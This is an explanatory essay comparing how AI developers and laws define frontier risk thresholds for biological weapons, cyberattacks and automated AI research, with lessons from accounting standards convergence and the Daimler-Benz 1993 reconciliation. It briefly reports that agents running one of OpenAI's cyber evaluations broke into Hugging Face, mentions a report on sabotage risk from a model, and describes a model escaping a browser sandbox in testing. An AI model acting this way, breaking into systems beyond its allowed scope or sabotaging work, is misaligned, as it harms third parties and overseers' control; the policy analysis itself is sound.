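# Making AI risk thresholds comparable across developers and jurisdictions: what accounting standards convergence teaches

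## What AI risk thresholds and accounting standards are, and why they are compared

In AI safety, a threshold is a line that a developer or government sets in advance, and a model that crosses it must have stronger safeguards than usual. An accounting standard is a rule for how a company reports its business in figures, such as when a sale counts as revenue. The two are compared because they share a problem. AI developers and governments each write thresholds in their own words and units, much as countries each wrote their own accounting rules, so outsiders struggle to compare the results. Accountants have worked on their version of the problem since the 1970s, with partial success.

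### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

Most AI thresholds appear in a safety framework, the published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and companies began publishing these policies that September. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covers twelve, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

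A developer starts from a threat model, meaning a plausible way its AI could lead to a disaster, such as a novice following the AI's advice to make a pathogen. It then works out what a model would have to be able to do to make this possible, and writes that down as the threshold. The developer tests the model, typically during training, before release and again afterwards. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, since a half-hearted test would make a dangerous model look safe. Some developers also leave a buffer, so that they act somewhat before a model reaches the threshold. If the results reach the threshold, the developer tightens security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who steals them run a copy) and restricts what users can get out of the model. If those safeguards are not ready, it is supposed to hold back the release or stop development.

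Not every framework has all of these parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Test results also don't always show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its deep research tool, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

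Developers and governments have set their thresholds using different kinds of quantities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association of large developers, sets out the main options and discusses the weaknesses of each fairly openly.

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites two examples. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Compute is easy to measure but is a poor proxy for danger, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, and a large model may be harmless. The Frontier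 Model Forum would use compute only as a first filter.

A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do so because they have decades of data and understand how aircraft fail. AI lacks both a comparable record and a settled list of failure modes.

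The remaining type is the capability threshold, which describes something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capabilities are more directly related to harm than compute is, and easier to test than a probability of mass death. Most frameworks therefore rely on capability thresholds, even though a capability alone is little evidence of who will use the model or how.

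### What developers promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul, and four more joined later. These voluntary commitments are the closest thing the field has to a common origin for its thresholds.

In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies' central promise is to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies also agreed to check whether a model had breached a threshold and how close it was, to explain how they had chosen the thresholds, and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. They would go ahead with a model only if they judged the remaining risk to be below the threshold. If no mitigation could keep it there, they would not develop or deploy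 the model at all. Each company was to publish a framework before the next summit, in France.

None of this set a unit of measurement. A company could define its thresholds using capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other factors. The text states that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it leaves out an important detail, which is who should be able to assess this.

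The day after the companies signed, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals due for discussion before the French summit (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Two years on, the companies' own thresholds still had little in common. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) describe them as ad hoc, thinly justified and often dependent on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. They worry about a race to the bottom, in which one company adopts a weaker or vaguer trigger and its competitors come under pressure to match it, while all of them can still claim to honor similar commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for thresholds or risk tiers but leave much of the defining to developers.

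### Accounting standards and the bodies behind them

Accounting in the United States was once in a similar state. In *One Year Later* (2025), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly recounts that the accountants' professional institute proposed "generally accepted accounting principles" after the 1929 crash, because companies had been showing investors misleading accounts. The principles mostly standardized what well-run businesses already did. Laws passed in 1933 and 1934 then required companies selling stock to the public to register with a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and to report regularly in a standard format. Congress left the content of the rules to the accountants.

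The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit body, has written those rules, known as US GAAP, since 1973. The SEC recognizes them and enforces their use. Outside auditors, who have privileged access to a company's books, check that it has followed them.

Most other large economies use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent body, counts more than 140 jurisdictions that require companies to apply the standards. The IASB cannot impose its standards, so each jurisdiction decides whether to adopt them.

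The same company can report different profits under different accounting standards. Suppose a European carmaker reports a profit of €100 million under IFRS after spending €10 million that year on developing an engine. IFRS puts development spending on the balance sheet as an asset if it meets certain tests, while US GAAP treats most such spending as an immediate cost. A reconciliation statement converts one result into the other and lists each adjustment. Here, it would start from €100 million, subtract €10 million on a separate line, and arrive at €90 million, before any tax effects.

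An equivalence decision is a regulator's ruling that another rulebook is good enough to accept in place of its own. The SEC made one in 2007, when it let foreign companies file IFRS accounts without a reconciliation. The carmaker could then report only the €100 million figure, and American investors would no longer see the €10 million figure.

Convergence means changing the rulebooks so that they differ less, usually by writing new rules together. If the two boards had agreed on a single treatment of development costs, the adjustment would be unnecessary. They have not, but in 2014 they issued a largely common standard on revenue.

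### Five decades of accounting convergence

The goal of making accounting standards comparable across countries predates both boards. FASB's *Comparability in International Accounting Standards* (2020) traces it to the late 1950s, when postwar economic integration increased the flow of capital across borders. The effort was first called harmonization, which meant reducing differences between the standards used in major markets. By the 1990s it was called convergence, and the goal had become a single set of high-quality standards for all of those markets.

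The organized effort to converge accounting standards began in 1973, the year the FASB was founded, with the International Accounting Standards Committee. Its standards were optional models for national standard setters, as Pacter (2005) explains in *What exactly is convergence?*. The IASB replaced the committee in 2001 and made convergence its mission.

In September 2002, the FASB and IASB met in Norwalk, Connecticut. In their *Memorandum of Understanding: “The Norwalk Agreement”* (2002), they pledged their best efforts to make their existing standards "fully compatible as soon as is practicable" and to coordinate future work so that the standards stayed compatible. This was a weaker commitment than making the standards identical. In the same year, according to the World Accounting Report, the EU made IFRS mandatory for listed groups from 2005, which gave the international standards a very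 large market.

According to *Relations with the US*, the European Commission wanted the SEC to stop demanding reconciliations from European companies, and talked about making a similar demand of companies in Europe that did not use IFRS. The two sides agreed on a road map for recognizing each other's rules as equivalent. The boards signed a further memorandum in 2006 with milestones for convergence, and in November 2007 the SEC dropped its reconciliation requirement for companies using IFRS.

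The United States did not adopt IFRS for its own companies, though many people then expected it to. An SEC staff report in 2012 gave no timeline for adoption. In January 2013, as the joint projects and joint board meetings neared their end, the Journal of Accountancy reported that the boards' leaders said they were still committed to global comparability, a looser aim than the one they had agreed to in Norwalk. The last big joint project, on leases, ended in 2016 with two separate standards.

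The American refusal did less damage than some had feared. George Mason University's *Does the world need a ‘universal language’ of accounting?* summarizes research by David Koo, John Jiang and Isabel Wang, who found that the share of firms outside North America using IFRS rose from 53.3% in 2011 to 76.7% in 2022, and that differences between the two rulebooks had peaked before 2012. Koo calls the arrangement "managed divergence" and suspects that two good rulebooks may be better than one, partly because people would fight harder to control a global monopoly.

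In 2026 there are still two sets of standards, and the 2007 settlement looks less secure. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, warned in September 2025 that the agency might review its 2007 decision if the IASB did not get "full, stable funding", as Thomson Reuters reported. The IFRS Foundation has cut staff costs by 15% and is shrinking the IASB from 14 members to 10. In March 2026 the chair of its trustees asked the European Parliament for more money, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Urged to Boost Funding for Global Accounting Standard-Setter* (2026).

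### Accounting as a model for AI

O'Reilly has made the most explicit proposal to copy accounting. In June 2023 he called for mandatory disclosure of how AI companies measure and control their systems, and he later helped found the AI Disclosures Project, which aimed to develop "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". He wanted companies to share their working practices, a private body to standardize them, auditors to check the results, and government to require companies to register and report. According to the foreword to his reposted essay, written a year into the project, the project struggled to find a standard language for such a young technology and "didn't get very far initially". It has since turned to the logs and monitoring data that companies already keep, and to technical protocols with disclosure built in.

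Others have looked to related kinds of reporting. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) would fit AI risks into disclosure frameworks that companies already use, such as the Carbon Disclosure Project. *Unmitigated?* (2026) takes climate reporting as its model, where patchy voluntary disclosure was followed by a common framework in 2017 and then by mandatory standards. The international version of those standards comes from the IASB's sister board, so this model partly relies on accounting's own institutions. But AI developers have no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which climate reporters could use from the start. An earlier search for precedents, *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), covered banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices, but not accounting.

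O'Reilly's precedent is the creation of one national rulebook backed by a single regulator. Many organizations in several jurisdictions already set AI thresholds, so the later, messier history between the FASB and the IASB seems the closer match.

The comparison is still loose. Accounts mostly record past transactions, in money, and an auditor checks them. Thresholds concern harm that may happen in the future, they have no agreed unit, and much of the evidence stays inside the company that ran the tests. The difference between past and future is a matter of degree, since accounts also contain forecasts. A bank, for example, has to estimate how many of its loans will go bad. But within a few years everyone can compare that estimate with the number that did. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of an engineered pandemic that way.

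The lack of a common unit is probably the bigger obstacle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that conventional risk management measures the severity and likelihood of harm, while AI developers use capability as a proxy and often consider only marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline. Developers also use different baselines. Some compare a model with human performance, and others with whatever their competitors have already released. Under the second method, total risk can rise year after year while each release appears to add little. Developers with different baselines may not be able to work out how far apart their assessments are, whereas two accountants who disagree about the carmaker's profit can at least agree that their figures differ by €10 million.

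A threshold also sets a minimum, which no accounting standard attempts to do. Anterola and colleagues define harmonization as a common minimum floor together with a shared procedure for measuring against it. Accountants have long experience with shared measurement but little with floors, because their standards govern how a company reports its profit without requiring it to make a certain amount.

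## How thresholds differ between developers and between laws

After the Seoul summit, each company wrote its own thresholds, and the resulting policies look similar in outline. METR surveyed twelve policies for nine elements and found most of the elements in most of the policies.

| Element | Policies that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
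| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

METR recorded whether each policy contains an element, not how much that element commits the company to. Magic, a coding start-up, gets the same credit for "illustrative" capability levels, with detailed tests to follow later, as OpenAI gets for two defined levels per risk. The rarest element, drawing out everything a model can do during testing, is also the one that comparisons depend on most, because the same score means different things if one developer does this thoroughly and another runs a quick test. The survey also covers a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since rewritten.

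The companies' wording can be compared on the three risks that METR found most often in the policies: biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. The Google DeepMind wording below comes from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, which both METR and Anterola and colleagues quote.

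### Biological weapons

| Developer and level | Who gets help | What the model makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploying it | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and deploying a new weapon, on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, without hiring one of a few hundred top specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
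| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with basic relevant training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or running the whole engineering or synthesis process for a biological threat with no human involved | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios | No generative AI |

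The first thresholds from Anthropic and OpenAI are similar but not quite the same. Anthropic's requires that a model could help a science graduate deploy a weapon with catastrophic potential, while OpenAI's requires only that it could help a novice create a known threat. A model that could help a student grow a dangerous bacterium, but not spread it, would reach OpenAI's threshold and arguably not Anthropic's.

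Google DeepMind uses a different unit, uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with a baseline. A model reaches the threshold only when its uplift adds enough expected harm. Applying the threshold requires estimating how many people would try to cause harm, how often they would succeed and how many others they would hurt. OpenAI's testers can skip these estimates and check whether the novice manages to make the thing.

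The companies also define skill levels differently. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate science degree, while the Microsoft framework that METR quotes gives a science education as its example of a medium-skilled actor. Microsoft has a separate category for low-skilled people, and it rates a model Critical if they could develop and deliver a known weapon much more easily with it. OpenAI reserves Critical for new threats and for models that work without people. The same evidence could therefore lead Microsoft to rate a model Critical and OpenAI to rate it High.

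The baselines also differ. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so in practice it may be close to Google DeepMind's "without generative AI". Anthropic's 2023 baseline, which it applies only to novel weapons, already includes some capable chatbots, so a model has to add more to stand out against it than against OpenAI's. All three baselines stay fixed as the technology improves, which avoids the problem of each release looking harmless next to the previous one.

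Meta's framework is more exposed to that problem. According to METR, Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a plain reading, a model stops being unique once a competitor releases something similar, so the same capability could meet the threshold one year and not the next. OpenAI applies some of the same reasoning later, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Anterola and colleagues point out that it then accounts for other developers' behavior through what it calls marginal risk.

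Comparing one company's thresholds over time is not much easier. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and its higher threshold concerned the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. The current version covers only chemical and biological weapons, and its higher threshold concerns a well-funded team. Anthropic (2026) revised that threshold again in May 2026 to better match the threat it had in mind.

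### Cyberattacks

| Developer and level | What the model can do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits, with no human help; or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None stated |
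| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No threshold | None |

Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's only cyber level describe roughly the same harm. But a model can reach the first without reaching the second, because OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on what would happen as a result. Suppose a model can automate attacks on moderately defended networks, but few criminals bother with such attacks and each one does little damage. OpenAI would have to call the model High, while Google DeepMind could reasonably decide that the model was still some way from its threshold. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at either of the other companies.

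Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* named sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues therefore list Anthropic as having no cyber threshold. That is right for that policy, but the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53, has a tiered system for evaluating models against several risks, including cyber offense. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) also proposed legislation that would require developers to test for offensive cyber operations, so it apparently regards the risk as serious enough for a law even though its main voluntary policy has no threshold for it.

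### Automated AI research

Developers worry about models that speed up AI research because these could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. This risk involves no weapon or attacker, so developers set their thresholds by comparing the model with their own staff or with the usual pace of progress.

| Developer and level | What counts as crossing | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | The expected pace, and the fastest pace sustained over three or more model generations without much help from AI |
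| OpenAI, High | The model has the same effect as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent exists; or a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the usual time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |

Anthropic's speed test is a doubling of the pace of progress, which fits a year's worth into about six months, while OpenAI's is a fivefold increase, which fits it into about ten weeks. If automation tripled the pace, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold. OpenAI would not have met its speed test for Critical, although it might have met the other condition for Critical or passed High long before.

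"Double" also needed a definition. The February version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. These differ because doubling the input to research doesn't necessarily double the output. In April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities, and the policy now includes a worked example. If computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

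Even a more clearly defined threshold can be hard to test. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. But it said that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, rather than relying on those assessments alone.

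Google DeepMind has thresholds for machine learning research too, and Anterola and colleagues believe that a single measure of the rate of progress could cover all three companies' wording. xAI's framework, which deals with malicious use and loss of control, has no such category.

### How a developer decides that a model has crossed

OpenAI describes its procedure in some detail in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, which are proxies for the real danger, and compares the results with scores it chose in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, so OpenAI then turns to experts who attack the model, outside consultants and more expensive third-party tests. The final decision is a "holistic judgment". OpenAI has sometimes treated a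 model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. It writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the model is safe. It concedes that one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's.

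xAI and Magic rely much more on benchmark scores, according to METR. How specific such a line can be is clear from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer. In it, a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outsider with the same challenges could check that. Nobody could check "removes existing bottlenecks" in the same way, since two competent testers could disagree about which bottlenecks matter.

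### What follows from a crossing

The policies differ at least as much in what happens when a model reaches a threshold as in how they word the threshold. Meta's three levels lead to three decisions, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarizes as release, do not release and stop development. The other two companies in the table have less direct rules.

| Developer and level | What the company has committed to |
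|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Tighter security, and for biological and cyber risks, safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI, Critical | A halt to further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Meta, high | No release |
| Meta, critical | An end to development, if the company cannot mitigate the risk |
| Anthropic, novel biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as its current ones, over more uses of the model, and advice to policymakers |

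Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February it has kept two lists for each threshold, one of what it plans to do itself and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry list on its own. For novel biological weapons, that list calls for security that could hold off even well-resourced attackers, which is much more than Anthropic's own list calls for.

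Anthropic argues that a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the field to careless ones, so that the company with the weakest protections sets the pace. Google DeepMind makes a milder version of the point, saying that its framework would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The argument is reasonable, but it makes thresholds harder to compare, because a reader has to know both where a company drew the line and how much of its response depends on what others do. Anthropic does at least want third parties to judge developers' safety arguments and countries to harmonize their standards of evidence, which follows naturally from its argument.

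One Chinese framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, proposes a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risks. The yellow line resembles the buffers that some Western companies leave below their thresholds, except that it has a name and its position is published.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Two models that appeared in April 2026 illustrate these differences. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed an entire simulated attack on a computer network in 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10.

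OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity. Its framework therefore required safeguards against misuse before outside release, tighter security, and protection against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. The classification was no longer unusual, since *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the first model OpenAI treated as High to February. Anthropic's model had the better result, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no cyber threshold.

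Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release anyway. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a selected group of companies and other organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. The model with no formal threshold therefore had the tighter limits on who could use it.

This can be read in Anthropic's favor, since a company that pays attention to its test results may not need a threshold to act on them, and a threshold written a year earlier might have led to a weaker response. But nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted the decision from the policy, or cited the policy to object if the company had released the model to everyone. Anyone comparing only the official classifications would have seen "High" for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Mythos Preview, which is roughly the reverse of what the test suggested.

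The test is weaker evidence than the two scores suggest. With only ten runs each, two equally capable models would produce a gap this large about one time in six. Anterola and colleagues consider a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network the best public proxy for the skills that cyber thresholds describe, but they do not treat it as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. None of the cyber thresholds in the table above specifies a number of successful runs, so classifying a model would have required judgment even if it had scored perfectly.

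### OpenAI's first Critical model

Four months later, OpenAI had to apply its highest level for the first time, announcing on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. The company was already dealing with a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents running one of its cyber evaluations.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, based on benchmark scores and expert testing. The model scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working exploits. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 newer ones, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. Experts then tested it against a well-defended browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. In a separate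 attack, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

Read literally, the framework says development should halt at that point until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI's response was more gradual. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused some training for two weeks while it secured its research systems. It continued smaller runs under stricter controls and restarted its largest one on 28 August. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

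The threshold clearly gave OpenAI a reason to delay, spend money on monitoring and tell the public what it had found. But OpenAI decided for itself that the new safeguards were sufficient, and a reader who took "halt further development" literally would probably have expected a longer pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company is now rewriting the framework, so the next model may face a different threshold.

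### Thresholds in law

The laws in the table below use computation to decide which models or developers they cover, and two of them also specify numerically how much harm counts as catastrophic. None of them sets a capability threshold of its own.

| Law | Compute threshold | Harm that counts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | A published framework that describes the developer's own thresholds and that the developer must follow |
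| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Largely as in California | The same figures as in California | Measures against catastrophic risk |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | 10²⁵ operations | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, with no figure | For developers that sign the code, measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached |
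| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations | No figure | Identifying and reducing risks over the system's whole life |

The EU and SB 53 set different compute thresholds, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would count as a systemic risk in the EU, unless its developer could show otherwise, but would fall below SB 53's threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on a legal compute threshold. Anthropic has proposed a law that would take a model's capabilities into account and use the developer's revenue and spending to identify the largest companies.

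California and New York come closest to using the same harm figure. The bill New York's legislature first passed set the line at 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the amended act uses California's 50. But that figure isn't enough to test a model, because the developer also has to decide how likely the model is to contribute to such an incident. SB 53 only requires the developer to describe how it "defines and assesses" the thresholds it has chosen for itself.

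SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a vague threshold is safer for the company than a precise one. The EU's code goes further by requiring measurable tiers, including one that the model has not yet reached. A developer therefore can't set all of its tiers below what its model can already do.

The laws have also led companies to keep two sets of risk thresholds. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California and the EU, and it acknowledges that its older *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. In the older document, severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the newer one, systemic risks include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a dollar figure at least a hundred times smaller.

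The newer document uses a lower harm figure than the older one, but its second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the older document's High and Critical tiers almost word for word, and the cyber tiers are nearly as close. Either both sizes of harm become likely at the same level of capability, or OpenAI kept its thresholds and attached the legal definition to them. The second explanation seems more plausible, since a model could presumably help someone kill 51 people well before it could help them kill thousands.

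The thresholds also differ in smaller ways. California's law counts serious injuries, while OpenAI mentions only deaths in its figure, which it gives as an example and not as a complete definition. The EU's code lists four main risks: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has published tiers for the first three, though its weapons tiers describe only chemical and biological threats. It describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and gives no tiers for that risk, even though the code calls for tiers for every risk a developer identifies. The public document is a summary of what OpenAI gives the EU, so the full version may include tiers for manipulation.

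Anthropic has split its rules in a similar way. Its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, for dangers such as a threat to human existence, while its compliance documents use the statutory definition. An outsider asking whether an Anthropic model has crossed a cyber threshold therefore has to specify which document they mean.

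## Reconciliation statements: restating one rulebook's result under another

One way to compare results under different rulebooks, without changing the rulebooks, is to make each company restate its own result under another one. For decades the SEC required these reconciliations from foreign companies that listed their shares in the United States. The requirement was easy to set up because nobody had to agree on whose accounting was better, but the companies had to calculate what their results would have been under rules they didn't otherwise use.

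### How Form 20-F worked

Foreign companies file their annual reports with the SEC on Form 20-F, unless Americans hold more than half of their voting shares and they have another strong tie to the United States, such as keeping most of their assets there. Companies that qualified for the form could report under their home rules if they showed how US GAAP would have changed their reported results.

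1. The company prepared its accounts under its home rules, and its auditor examined them.
2. Its accountants looked for everything that US GAAP would treat differently and described each material difference in words.
3. They started from the home-rule profit and added or subtracted each difference on its own line, including the effects on tax, until they reached the profit under US GAAP.
4. They did the same for shareholders' equity, which is what would be left for the owners after the company paid its debts.

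The equity adjustment is often much larger than the profit adjustment, because it includes the differences from earlier years. Suppose the carmaker from the first section put €10 million of development spending on its balance sheet in each of three years and has not yet written any of it off. Ignoring tax, its third-year profit would be €10 million lower under US GAAP and its equity €30 million lower.

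A reconciliation didn't produce a full set of American accounts. When a rulebook offers a choice of methods, a company may choose one under its home rules and another under US GAAP, so some differences come from the company's choices rather than the rules. Differences from old mergers also persist after the rules have changed. The accounting firm KPMG told the SEC that even with a reconciliation, users could not assume that a foreign company's figures were directly comparable with an American company's.

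### Daimler-Benz in 1993

On 30 March 1993, SEC chairman Breeden (1993) announced in *The Listing of Shares of Daimler-Benz in the U.S. Securities Market* that the agency had completed talks with Daimler-Benz, the maker of Mercedes cars. That October, Daimler-Benz became the first German company on the New York Stock Exchange.

Daimler-Benz reported a profit of DM 615 million for 1993 under German rules. Under US GAAP it had a loss, which Logue and Seward (2000) put at DM 1,839 million in *Anatomy of a Governance Transformation*. The amounts below are from the company's Form 20-F, and most of the explanations are from its annual report, *Positioning for the future*.

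| Line | DM million | Why the rules gave different results |
|---|---|---|
| Net income under German rules | 615 | |
| Minority interests | −13 | US GAAP left out the share of profit that belonged to other owners of subsidiaries |
| Provisions, reserves and valuation differences | −4,262 | German law allowed much larger reserves against possible losses |
| Long-term contracts | +78 | German rules recorded profit when a job was finished, US GAAP as the work went on |
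| Goodwill and acquisitions | −287 | German rules let a company charge the premium it paid for a business straight to equity, while US GAAP made it write the premium off against profit over time |
| Pensions and other retirement benefits | −624 | US GAAP required allowances for future pay rises and retirees' health care |
| Foreign currency translation | −40 | German rules counted unrealized losses only, US GAAP gains as well |
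| Financial instruments | −225 | As for currency |
| Other | +292 | Smaller differences, for example in inventories and leasing |
| Deferred taxes | +2,627 | US GAAP counted more of the expected future tax savings as an asset |
| Net loss under US GAAP | −1,839 | |

The largest line in the reconciliation concerns reserves. If a company set aside DM 100 in a good year against unspecified future trouble and released it in a bad year, German rules would lower the good year's profit by DM 100 and raise the bad year's by the same amount. US GAAP would not allow the reserve, so neither year's profit would change. The bad year's profit would therefore be DM 100 lower under US GAAP than under German rules, although the company would have the same amount of money.

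In 1993, Daimler-Benz changed its German accounts to bring them closer to US GAAP. The change produced a one-time gain of DM 2.6 billion before tax in the German accounts. Most of the reserves behind that gain had never been recognized under US GAAP, so releasing them added no profit there. The change therefore widened the gap between the company's German and US results for that year.

The same reserves had the opposite effect on equity. Under US GAAP they still belonged to the shareholders, and removing them from the company's liabilities and asset values added DM 5.8 billion to its equity. The company therefore showed higher profit but lower equity under German rules than under US GAAP, so an investor's view of whether German rules flattered it would have depended on which figure they looked at.

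Logue and Seward consider the American figures more informative because they left less room for a company to hide profit in good years and draw on it in bad ones. That is a fair point about the reserves, but the US result also relied on judgment. Without the deferred tax line, the loss would have been almost DM 4.5 billion, and part of that line had value only if the company later earned enough to use its tax losses.

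Over the next two years the totals moved together.

| Year | Result under German rules | Result under US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | DM 1.5 billion profit | DM 1.4 billion profit |
| 1993 | DM 0.6 billion profit | DM 1.8 billion loss |
| 1994 | DM 0.9 billion profit | DM 1.1 billion profit |
| 1995 | DM 5.7 billion loss | DM 5.7 billion loss |

The 1995 totals matched mostly by luck. According to Daimler-Benz, US GAAP required extra write-downs of factories, equipment and goodwill, but deferred taxes and unrealized gains on securities offset them. Anyone comparing only the totals might have thought the two rulebooks had become the same.

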